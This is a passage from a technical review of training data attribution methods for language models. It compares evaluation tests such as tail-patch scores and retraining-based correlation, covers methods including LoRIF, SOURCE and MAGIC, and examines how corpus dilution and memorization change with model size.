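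The least compressed setting did best on both models. Reducing f from 128 to 16 doubled LoRIF's score on OLMo-3-7B, so compression was lowering its score, and there is no sign that it had stopped doing so at f = 16.

A language model also judged the top-ranked document for each query, and its ratings put the methods in a similar order. On Apertus-70B, it rated 41% of LoGRA's top documents completely irrelevant, compared with 16% of LoRIF's. Relevance is a weak test of influence, but a completely irrelevant top document suggests that the attribution may be wrong.

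The scores for the two models can't be compared. Chang and colleagues recommend taking the extra training step with the original training settings, but developers train large models with very large batches on thousands of processors. The LoRIF paper used settings chosen by hand so that the step would change the model noticeably without damaging it badly. These were 8 documents and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for OLMo-3-7B, and 48 documents and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Apertus-70B. The fall in LoRIF's best score from 0.99 to 0.39 could come entirely from those choices. The test also has no maximum score, unlike the LDS, so it can rank methods on one model but can't show whether a method loses accuracy between two models.

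The tail-patch test also measures something different from retraining, because adding a document to a finished model is not the reverse of leaving it out of the whole run. Suppose that document A taught a model that Canberra is Australia's capital, and the model now gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 when it reads A. A plain gradient step raises the output score for "Canberra" in proportion to 1 minus that probability, which is 0.01 for A and 0.5 for an unfamiliar page on which the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5. The unfamiliar page would do much better in the test even if the model had learned the fact entirely from A. Influence functions use the same end-of-training gradients, so they also underrate A, and the test cannot reveal the error.

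### Does the tail-patch score agree with retraining?

The LoRIF paper checks the tail-patch score against the LDS on GPT2-small, where both are computable. The two scores had a nearly linear relationship across methods and settings, except for a method that compares hidden states instead of gradients. The paper concludes that the tail-patch score can stand in for the LDS on larger models.

That conclusion is too strong. Their chart includes the same methods at several levels of compression, and heavy compression would lower a method's score on almost any sensible test. It is harder for tests to agree on the ranking of different methods. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers who wrote *LoRIF*, reports both scores for four methods on GPT2-small trained on WikiText-103.

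| Method | LDS | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC curvature with projected gradients | 0.151 | 5.54 |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 7.77 |
| LoGRA | 0.114 | 6.34 |
| Gradient dot product (TracIn, final model only) | 0.063 | 4.66 |

The method with the best LDS ranks third on the tail-patch test. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.4, though four methods are too few to estimate it well. The order of methods in each column stayed the same after Li and colleagues improved every method by learning how much weight to give each layer.

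One possible reason for the disagreement is that the tail-patch test uses only the top of the ranking, while the LDS adds up the scores of every document. Another is that better curvature estimates should do little to improve tail-patch results. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the query's loss falls by about the learning rate times the dot product of the query gradient and the average gradient of the retrieved documents, and the inverse Hessian does not appear in that product. But this doesn't explain why the plain dot product came last. The step may be too large for the approximation, or the optimizer may rescale the gradients.

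LoGRA's LDS also varies between the two studies. In Li and colleagues' study, LoGRA kept about 442,000 numbers per document and reached 0.114. In the LoRIF experiments, it kept a fifth as many and reached 0.137. Differences in retraining noise or training settings could explain the gap.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compared the tail-patch score with the effect of actually removing training passages. They trained a GPT-2-style model on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg and generated sentences with it. For four of these sentences, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that each method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the passages chosen by their own method, DABGO, raised the loss on the sentences more than removing those chosen by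 TrackStar or by two text-search methods. DABGO also had the best tail-patch scores for larger numbers of passages, and they take this agreement as validation of the tail-patch test.

The test was validated on only four sentences and differs slightly from the one used for OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. Berdoz and colleagues measure the absolute change in the query's probability, so a passage that lowers it scores as high as one that raises it by the same amount. On the literary corpus, even random passages changed the probability by 43–54%, which suggests the extra training step was very disruptive.

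DABGO also has a built-in advantage on the tail-patch test. It trains the model for ten steps towards the query and ten steps away from it, then ranks passages by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models. The test trains on the passages and measures the resulting change on the query. For small plain gradient steps, both changes are proportional to the same dot product of gradients, so a method like DABGO is bound to do fairly well. The retraining result does not depend on this relationship, so it is better evidence for DABGO.

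Keyword matching also does well. On a corpus of Wikipedia abstracts, the passage that BM25 ranked highest changed the query's probability by 159%, compared with 4% for TrackStar's top passage. One training step on a text with the same words makes those words more probable, whether or not the model originally learned them from that text.

### Tests on practical tasks

*DATE-LM* tests attribution methods on tasks developers might use them for, with models of about one billion parameters and with Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 ordinary chat examples and fewer than 100 unsafe ones, and each method had to find the unsafe ones. A harder version adds examples in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, averaged over three sets of unsafe examples.

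| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B, with refusals | Llama-3.1-8B, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.759 | 0.989 | 0.597 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.481 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.686 | 0.567 | 0.510 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.371 | 0.302 | 0.234 |

All three gradient methods did worse on the larger model in both versions of the task. LESS, which adjusts gradients for the optimizer, compresses them to 8,192 numbers at both sizes, so it compresses the 8-billion-parameter model's gradients much more heavily. But gradient cosine similarity doesn't compress gradients and also did worse, so compression is unlikely to be the only cause. The two models also differ in pretraining and fine-tuning batch size, so this is weak evidence of an effect of size. EK-FAC was left out because it needed too much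 memory and compute at 8 billion parameters in this setup.

These figures depend on giving each method labelled unsafe examples as queries, but an auditor usually starts from the model's own output. When the queries were instead a one-billion-parameter model's unsafe responses, LESS's score on one of the three sets fell from 0.724 to 0.006. The OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B tests also used the models' own responses as queries, and it isn't possible to tell from their scores whether a similar drop occurred.

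A second task in *DATE-LM* comes closer to testing influence. The researchers taught a model false facts by consistently swapping one name for another, such as Google for Microsoft, in half of the relevant examples. For the questions on which the model had learned the false answer, they used each method to look for the responsible examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient cosine similarity and hidden-state similarity both had a recall of about 63% among their top 50 examples.

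The researchers then removed each method's top ten examples per name and fine-tuned the model again. The model still gave the false answer on 20% of the questions when the examples were chosen by hidden-state similarity, but on only 1% when they were chosen by gradient cosine similarity. A test that counts correct labels would have missed this difference. However, the comparison lacks a control run that removes random examples, and the researchers had chosen questions on which the model gave the false answer every time. Some of the drop could therefore be chance.

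The evidence for gradient methods was weaker in data selection. The researchers chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to improve Llama-3.1-8B on a particular benchmark. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 60.2% with random selection, 60.0% with LESS and 58.4% with gradient cosine similarity. This test measures the usefulness of the scores more directly than their accuracy.

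### What could replace the substitutes

The OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B tests cover only fine-tuning data, as the LoRIF paper acknowledges. If someone asked Apertus-70B for the capital of Australia, it would give an answer it very probably learned in pretraining. LoRIF would still rank 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for that answer, and a tail-patch test would give high scores to any that mention Canberra.

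Fine-tuning takes so much less compute than pretraining that retraining is possible at these sizes. The researchers cut OLMo-3-7B's 2.2 million fine-tuning examples to 1,024 tokens each. By the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, one pass over these examples takes at most 9.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. At that rate, 100 runs on half the data take at most 4.7 × 10²¹, about 40% of the compute needed for Dagli and colleagues' 256 runs at 1.38 billion parameters. The same calculation for Apertus-70B, with examples of 512 tokens, gives 4.1 × 10²², about three and a half times the compute for those 256 runs. Longer examples, several passes or repeated seeds would increase both figures.

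A university could run the retraining test on smaller fine-tuning sets. Training Llama-3.1-8B once on *DATE-LM*'s 10,000 chat examples took about 24 GPU-hours, so 100 runs, each on half the examples, would take about 1,200. The study of how models learn grammar used nearly five times that many to validate its own results by retraining.

An LDS of this kind would measure the accuracy of LoGRA and LoRIF on the large model, with the compression they use at that size. Repeating it at several values of f would show whether accuracy depends on the share of the gradient kept or on the absolute number of dimensions. An auditor could then work out how much storage attribution needs for a model of a given size, at least for what the model learned in fine-tuning.

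## Larger corpora and longer training

Fine-tuning sets are small, and models often train on them for several epochs. Vary and colleagues' corpus for GPT-2 small had 4,656 chunks of text, about 2.4 million tokens, and each retrained model trained for three epochs on a random half of the chunks. Frontier models pretrain on trillions of tokens and see most documents about once. Each document is a far smaller share of the corpus, and much more training can follow the single step that used it. An auditor may also be unable to score every document.

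### How a growing corpus dilutes each document

A simplified model shows what dilution could do to an LDS. Suppose that leaving document i out of a corpus of n documents changes the query's output by aᵢ/n, where aᵢ does not depend on n, and that the effects of several documents add up. Let s be the standard deviation of the aᵢ. If a researcher trains models on random halves of the corpus, each document is present half the time and contributes about (aᵢ/n)²/4 to the variance of the output. (The average effect cancels because every subset has the same size.) Adding up n such contributions gives a variance of s²/(4n), so

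**spread of outputs across subsets = s / (2√n)**

The data cause less variation between subsets as the corpus grows. If the retraining noise σ_ε stays the same, the noise ratio λ from the attenuation formula becomes 4nσ_ε²/s², which grows in proportion to n. The table starts from the λ of 0.39 that Vary and colleagues measured on GPT-2 small and shows how much of a method's true correlation the test would still measure.

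| Size of corpus | λ | Share registered with one seed | Share registered with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |
| 10 times larger | 3.9 | 45% | 75% |
| 100 times larger | 39 | 16% | 34% |
| 1,000 times larger | 390 | 5% | 11% |

With a corpus 1,000 times larger, which would still have only 2.4 billion tokens, a method with a true correlation of 0.46 would score 0.023 in a one-seed test. Bringing the score back to 85% of the true correlation would take a thousand seeds per subset.

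The assumption that retraining noise stays constant is doubtful. Some of the noise comes from the order in which the model reads the data. If reshuffling changes each document's effect by a random amount of order 1/n, the sum of these changes has a variance of order 1/n, which shrinks as fast as the signal. This argument doesn't apply to noise from random initialization, which the 0.39 figure excludes because every run started from the same pretrained weights.

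One published result suggests that λ grows more slowly than the simplified model predicts. Dagli and colleagues' largest model trained on 18.2 billion tokens, about 7,600 times as many as in the GPT-2 corpus. The simplified model would put λ near 3,000, so even a perfect method would score about 0.02 with one seed. The best method they tested scored 0.17, which would require a λ below about 34. This is weak evidence because there are doubts about how they obtained their ground truth and the two setups differ, but it suggests that the table's last row is too pessimistic for at least some queries.

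The model helps explain why leave-one-out tests are so noisy. Single-document effects have a spread of s/n, so their λ is n/4 times larger than the λ for random halves. For the 4,656 chunks, the single-document λ is about 450. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that every method they tested scored much worse when the retrained models lacked only one example.

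### When the dilution model fails

Dilution is much weaker if a query depends on only a few documents. If only m documents affect the query, the spread falls with √m, and the rest of the corpus can grow without changing it. A larger crawl would add to the thousands of pages stating that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it might add none to the perhaps ten pages that give the founding date of a small museum. So λ could rise steeply for common knowledge and barely change for rare facts, and an LDS averaged over both kinds of query would mix the two. Larger models can also memorize more individual documents, which would give those documents larger effects than in the dilution model.

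Duplicates break the assumption that effects add up, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them. If either of two copies is enough to teach a fact, both have a leave-one-out effect of zero, so the sum of these effects predicts the same output for every subset. But a quarter of random half-size subsets contain neither copy, and models trained on them don't learn the fact. *Bergson* describes the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a document's contribution over all possible smaller corpora, as an exact solution in principle. Each copy's Shapley value would be half the effect, and sums of these values would have a correlation of 0.82 with the real outputs. Computing Shapley values exactly would take far more retraining than computing an LDS.

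Researchers can also avoid dilution by removing documents in groups. If a corpus comes from 1,000 websites and they remove half of the websites each time, the spread depends on how much the websites' average effects differ, regardless of how many pages each has. Random groups would not help, because their average effects would be nearly equal. However, this test measures whether a method ranks websites correctly, and an auditor usually wants to know about individual documents.

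### Searching only part of the corpus

The tests on small models score every training document. Computing a gradient for every document in a frontier corpus takes about as much compute as training the model, so an auditor might score only a sample.

Skipping documents lowers the LDS even if every score is exact. The method's prediction for a subset is then a sum over the scored documents only, and the rest of the variation looks like noise. Under the additive model above, with effects that average about zero, the correlation between the prediction and the true output is

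**√(share of the total squared influence that the scored documents hold)**

A random 1% of the documents accounts for about 1% of the squared influence, so perfect scores for that sample would give a correlation of 0.1. Grosse and colleagues needed five million sequences for most queries, which would be about 0.026% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Perfect scores for a random sample of that size would give an LDS of about 0.016.

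A good filter could do much better than a random sample. If a keyword search found 0.1% of the documents and those documents accounted for 60% of the squared influence, exact scores for them would give an LDS of 0.77. But nobody can calculate that share without knowing the influence of the documents left out, and a keyword filter would miss influential documents that share few words with the query.

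Sampling has the opposite effect on tests that count how often a method finds the right document, because a smaller pool contains fewer wrong answers. Suppose the scores of irrelevant documents follow a bell curve, and the true source scores five standard deviations above their average. In a pool of 10,000 documents, the source would almost certainly rank first. In a pool of ten billion, about 2,900 irrelevant documents would outrank it, even though the method is equally good in both cases. *DATE-LM* hid its unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats, so its results probably overstate how well a method would search a pretraining corpus, even for a model of the same size.

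### When the model reads a document

The standard influence function uses gradients from the finished model, so a document's score doesn't depend on when the document appeared in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that influence changes during training and can reverse sign.

Their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models that, like neural networks, have no single best set of weights. The theory describes learning as a distribution over possible weights, which narrows as data accumulate. In some models the distribution moves abruptly from one kind of solution to another. During such a transition, a share π of the probability is on the new solution and the rest is on the old one. The covariance between a document's loss and the query's loss then has two parts:

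**covariance = average covariance within each solution + π(1 − π) · Δd · Δq**

Δd and Δq are the differences in the document's loss and the query's loss between the two solutions. In Bayesian influence functions, a positive covariance means the document helps. Suppose the covariance within each solution is −0.2, and moving to the new solution lowers the document's loss by 1 and the query's loss by 2. Before and after the transition, the total covariance is −0.2, so the document counts as harmful. Halfway through, the second part adds 0.25 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, which raises the total to 0.3, so the document counts as helpful.

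Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. It learns to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. While it learns the first distinction, training on a dog helps it with a sparrow, since both are animals. When it starts to distinguish mammals from birds, the dog example starts to hurt its performance on the sparrow. Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog example, compared losses throughout training, and found a similar pattern. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the effect was largest when the period covered its predicted peak.

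They then measured influence between kinds of token at several checkpoints of the open Pythia language models. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text grew from around step 128 until about step 30,000, then fell. Earlier research had found that Pythia's induction circuits, which copy such patterns, form and weaken on a similar schedule. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training but soon had the opposite effect.

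The evidence from Pythia is weaker than that from the linear network because it consists mainly of a match in timing. An intervention on a small language model adds some causal support. Giving extra weight to repeated patterns just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier. These results concern broad types of token, whereas auditors usually ask about particular documents. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between their theory, which describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and how developers train networks.

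If influence depends on timing, scores from the final checkpoint could become less accurate in longer runs. In the GPT-2 test with three passes through the data, each model trained on its whole dataset during the last third of training, when its weights were already fairly close to their final values. In a single pass, a model trains on half of the documents before the halfway point. In a longer run, more transitions could also happen between when the model trains on a document and when training ends. An LDS from a model that trained on its data several times therefore doesn't test the case where final-checkpoint scores are most likely to be inaccurate.

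### SOURCE

Some attribution methods use information from the whole training run. SOURCE, the method from Bae and colleagues that treats a run as several segments of constant curvature, needs only a few saved checkpoints. Consider a direction in weight space with curvature σ, and a segment of K steps with learning rate η. For a document that the model reads in this segment, SOURCE multiplies the document's gradient along the direction by

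**(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ**

and then by e^(−ηKσ) for each later segment. The second factor represents forgetting. It is close to zero for steep directions, where later training quickly pulls the weights back, and close to one for flat directions.

The two-parameter model, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, shows how much timing can matter. Document A pushes the steep parameter and document B pushes the flat one. Suppose the run has two segments, each with ηK = 1, and the gradients are the same in both.

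| Document | Score if read in the first half | Score if read in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| A (steep direction) | 0.009 | 0.49 |
| B (flat direction) | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The ordinary influence function gives document B four times the score of document A, regardless of when the model trained on each. SOURCE estimates that the two documents matter about equally if the model trained on B early and A late, but that B matters almost 90 times as much as A if the order is reversed.

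With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an ordinary influence function with a damping constant of 1/(ηK), so training ten times longer at the same learning rate requires a tenth of the damping. A damping constant chosen for a short run would suppress the flat directions too much in a long one. Grosse and colleagues' rule sets damping from the average curvature, regardless of training length.

Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with other methods on models of 560,000 to 120 million parameters. It had the highest LDS on every standard task except image classification on CIFAR-10, where it was still better at finding the training images whose removal changed a prediction. Its advantage was larger on networks trained for only three epochs (passes through the data) and on networks trained on one dataset and then another. In both cases, SOURCE scores from a single run usually beat the other methods'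 averages over ten runs. The second case resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but those experiments used small image datasets. The only language model in the comparison was GPT-2 on WikiText-2.

SOURCE needs a Hessian approximation and a set of training gradients at each checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes six times as much compute as EK-FAC. A variant that averages the weights within each segment takes three times as much with three segments. The compute doesn't grow directly with the number of training steps, but a longer run may need more segments if the curvature keeps changing. In one-pass training, unlike in the small tests, each document belongs to one segment, so an auditor who knows the reading order would need its gradient only at the checkpoints in that segment.

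### Exact derivatives through the training run

MAGIC avoids SOURCE's approximations by working backwards through every training step. At each step, it records how much each document in the batch contributed, then updates the query gradient to refer to the weights before that step. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm stores a few and recomputes the others. For T training steps, it computes about T + T log T steps and keeps about log T states in memory. Log T is only 1.8 times as large for a run of a million steps as for a run of 2,000.

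In 2019, exact differentiation through training had reached only 300,000 parameters. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) extended the technique behind MAGIC to models with up to 2 billion parameters. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97 on Gemma-2B, but that test was easier than the model's size suggests because the run trained only a small set of weights added to the original model.

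Longer training makes the exact derivative harder to use. Each backward step multiplies the gradient by a matrix that depends on the curvature, which can enlarge the gradient in some directions. A component that grows by 0.1% per step grows by 29% over 256 steps, but by a factor of about 10¹³ over 30,518 steps, the length of the full pretraining run on which *MathaMAGICal* reported an overflow. Even if the computer could store such a derivative, it would hold only for extremely small changes in the data, so it would poorly predict the effect of removing a document.

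Ilyas and Engstrom state that MAGIC requires a smooth training process, in which small changes to the data weights change the derivative only slightly, and that many standard training recipes are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the documents in those early steps, when some kinds of influence change fastest, according to the stagewise results.

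MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass for every query. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes. Since differentiation is linear, one backward pass can calculate the influence on a weighted combination of queries. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose B combinations of the k queries, where B is smaller than k.
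2. Run one backward pass for each combination. The result is a list of influences, one for each training example.
3. Run a forward pass of differentiation to find how much each query's own influence list overlaps with that result.
4. Estimate each query's influence list as the closest mixture of the B results.

SPELL, the version designed for a high LDS, chooses combinations that treat all queries as equally important. Otherwise the queries with the largest influences would dominate. On the language model, the sizes of the influence lists differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

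The researchers fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 chunks of children's stories for 256 steps. They attributed 500 queries and retrained 300 models, each without a random 1% of the data, keeping the random seed fixed.

| Method | Backward passes | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.45 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.55 |
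| MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 |

Chen and colleagues show that a query's LDS is approximately the length of the captured part of its influence list divided by the list's full length. If 500 influence lists were equally long and had nothing in common, 50 passes would capture a tenth of the squared length, for an LDS of √0.1 ≈ 0.32. Random combinations scored almost exactly that, so SPELL improves only modestly on this worst case. With 50 passes, the LDS also fell as the researchers added queries. The compute depends on the number of passes, as they point out, but an auditor with many more queries would need more passes to keep the same accuracy.

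Fixing the seed removes retraining noise from the test. In a standard LDS, that noise would hide effects made small by dilution. In a comparison on 600 queries, exact influences scored 0.98 even on the quarter with the smallest influence. Predictions can still become less accurate when a test removes more data. On CIFAR-10, the LDS of exact influences fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the share of data removed rose from 1% to 5%, though on the language model it stayed above 0.99.

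At three to five training runs per backward pass, the 100 passes used to get SPELL's 0.55 would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs, not counting the forward passes. A standard LDS with 100 subsets, each holding half of the data, takes the equivalent of 50 full runs. Any developer with enough compute to attribute 500 queries this way on a large model would therefore also have enough to test other methods on that model by retraining it.

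## Memorization in larger models

Attribution is easiest when the model has copied the query passage from its training data. If a model is given the opening words of a software licence and recites the rest, the sources are the documents that contain the licence, and a text search can list them. If the model instead explains in its own words why Canberra became Australia's capital, hundreds of documents may each have contributed a little. A test set with many recited passages therefore makes a method look more accurate than it is on other outputs.

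Suppose a method has an LDS of 0.5 on recited passages and 0.1 on everything else. If 40% of the test queries are recitations, its average LDS is 0.26. If only 5% are recitations on another model, its average there is 0.12. We therefore can't use the average from a small model to predict the average on a large one without knowing how often each model recites.

### How recitation changes with size

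The usual measure comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They prompt a model with a passage from its training data and generate the most probable next token at each step. If the output exactly matches the next 50 tokens of the document, they count those tokens as extractable.

"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" measured how often models reproduced the continuation of a training text when prompted with the text before it. The test used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. The sample deliberately included many repeated texts and long prompts. On that sample, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of continuations reproduced by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies in the corpus and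 with the length of the prompt. The largest model reproduced 33% of the continuations after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450.

Larger models also predict unseen text better, so Carlini and colleagues ran the same prompts on GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web text. These models completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its completions came from memorizing the passages in training.

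How much memorization increases with model size depends heavily on the sample. On passages drawn at random from the Pile, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced the end of a 1,000-token sequence 7% of the time and the 125-million-parameter model 4% of the time. This 48-fold increase in size added three percentage points, compared with about 32 on the sample rich in duplicates. If the trend on that sample continued, it would reach 100% at roughly two trillion parameters, so it must eventually flatten.

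Training data can affect memorization more than model size does. OPT-66B, which trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has about 500 times fewer parameters. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful curation or a slight shift in the data was responsible.

More recent studies also generally find that larger models recite more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters trained under the same conditions. The smaller model recited less, and exact recitation of randomly chosen passages was too rare at that size for a stable comparison. Many attribution tests use models of about this size or smaller, so some may contain hardly any recited queries. In *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, the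 larger GPT-style models recited more, but the largest mT5 model did not follow this pattern.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how readily the three sizes of Llama 2 reproduce books. The larger models reproduced more passages and gave higher probability to the passages that smaller models reproduced.

However, when a frontier model's output matches a training document word for word, the match is weaker evidence that the document produced the output than it would be for a small model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separates passages that a model reproduces because it read them from passages that it could have predicted anyway. Larger models reproduced more passages of both kinds, but the memorized share generally fell.

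### Do small models predict what a large one recites?

A proxy model poorly predicts which training data influence a large model if the large model recites passages that the proxy does not. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested for such differences in recitation among the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the comparison isolates the effect of size. The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly.

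They then treated each smaller model's recitations as predictions of what the 12-billion-parameter model would recite. Precision is the share of the small model's recited sequences that the large model also recited. Recall is the share of the large model's recited sequences that the small model also recited. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the number of sequences the small model recited to the number the large model recited.

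| Model | Precision | Recall | Sequences recited, relative to the 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.21 |
| 410 million | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.43 |
| 1 billion | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.55 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.72 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.90 |

If a small model recites a passage, a larger one almost certainly does too, but the larger model often recites passages that the small one doesn't. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model missed about half of what a model 12 times its size recited, and the smallest Pythia model missed 80%. That smallest model took about 1/170 as much compute to train as the largest, which is close to the gap at which Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models' losses on whole corpora closely tracked a large model's. A small model can evidently be good enough for comparing corpora and still miss most of the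 passages that a large model has memorized.

The danger for an auditor is in documents that the large model recites and the proxy does not. For these, scores computed on the proxy may spread the credit over many loosely related documents, even though the large model's output depends on one.

Part of the disagreement is unrelated to size. Biderman and colleagues also compared the finished 12-billion-parameter model with its own earlier checkpoints, using only sequences it had already read by the earliest one. With about 14% of training left, about 6% of the sequences the model recited were ones it would later stop reciting (precision was 0.943), and it did not yet recite 8% of the final set. Whether a model recites a borderline sequence can therefore change without any change in size. A second run of the largest model with a different random seed would show how much recall to expect between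 models of the same size, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The all-or-nothing definition adds to this instability, because a model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right counts as not having memorized the sequence. The near-verbatim study of Llama 2 suggests that a looser measure might transfer better, since a larger model sometimes reproduced exactly the passages that a smaller one had reproduced almost exactly. However, its evidence is a visual comparison of books, and it describes the near matches only as an indicator.

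Biderman and colleagues studied one family of models, repeated their experiments on versions trained on deduplicated text, and warn that the results may not hold for other training setups. Their largest model is also tiny compared with current frontier models. Extrapolating from the table suggests that a proxy hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model would miss most of its recitations, if the frontier model recites at a roughly similar rate. Whether it does depends on how much text it was trained on per parameter.

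### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measures memorization in bits. A model that gives a text probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits. If a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language needs 150 bits for a passage and the model under study needs 110, the 40-bit difference is the information the model has stored about that passage in particular. By this definition, a passage can be partly memorized even if the model cannot recite it, and an answer that any competent model would produce, such as the result of a sum, does not count as memorized.

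To find the most a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

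In other estimates, capacity also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits per parameter differs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data experiment with a different type of transformer and gets about 0.8.

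A model's storage per training token is its capacity per parameter divided by the number of training tokens per parameter. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now often use far more. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Bits per token at 0.8 bits per parameter | Bits per token at 3.6 bits per parameter |
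|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small on Vary and colleagues' fine-tuning corpus | 0.02 | 42 | 190 |
| Dagli and colleagues' largest model | 13 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Any model at the rule of thumb | 20 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1,875 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

If a token of ordinary text carries about 3 bits of information that a good model can't predict, a model that follows the rule of thumb could store at most 6% of its corpus word for word, and the Llama model at most 0.06%. The real shares must be lower, because the same parameters also have to store grammar, facts and everything else the model learns. GPT-2 small, by contrast, has far more capacity than it would need to memorize its whole fine-tuning corpus, even allowing for what it had already learned in pretraining. So the most precise retraining test in the literature, which measured an LDS of 0.46 for EK-FAC, used a model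 with far more capacity relative to its training data than a model in any frontier pretraining run has.

A model can store a larger fraction of its training corpus when it has more parameters, and a smaller fraction when the corpus is larger. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a larger model can store more text in total but the same fraction of its corpus. If the corpus grows faster than the parameter count, the fraction shrinks, even though the total still rises. The GPT-Neo and Pythia comparisons held the data nearly constant while the models grew, so storage capacity per token rose with model size, and recitation increased faster than it would have if the data had grown too.

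### Why some passages survive dilution

The average number of bits per token is a poor predictor of which texts a model will recite. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or some 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. The largest therefore had about 170 times as much storage available per token, yet it recited only about five times as many sequences. The smallest still recited some sequences, even though it was trained on more text per parameter than the Llama model in the table.

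Models probably use most of their capacity on texts that appear many times. Morris and colleagues removed repeated sequences from web text more carefully than usual, trained models on increasingly large amounts of it, and measured how often the models could complete a passage. As the corpus grew, the completion rate for training passages fell almost exactly to the rate for passages the models had never read. The models could still complete some training passages, but only ones they could have completed without training on them. Carlini and colleagues likewise found that their models rarely memorized text that appeared just once.

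If this holds at frontier scale, the passages a model recites will mostly be ones with many copies, such as licences, scripture and famous speeches. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) relies on a similar pattern, assuming that a model's accuracy at predicting widely copied texts depends mainly on its size. It uses that accuracy to put lower bounds on the size of models whose developers have not disclosed it.

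When a recited passage has few distinct sources but many copies in the training data, each copy's leave-one-out effect is close to zero because the other copies remain. This is a problem for attribution tests because a method that gives every copy a high score looks right to a person reading the results but gets the leave-one-out effects wrong. The copies would rank no higher than unrelated documents under a method that predicted those effects perfectly.

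Faster memorization in larger models could counteract dilution for rare texts. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), larger models memorized random binary sequences in fewer training steps, and *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that larger Pythia models also memorize faster. A frontier model trains on most documents about once, so if it memorizes more from a single pass, individual documents would matter more than the simple dilution model predicts. How far this holds for ordinary text at large scale is unknown. Unlike random sequences, ordinary documents have features in common, which a model can learn to save capacity.

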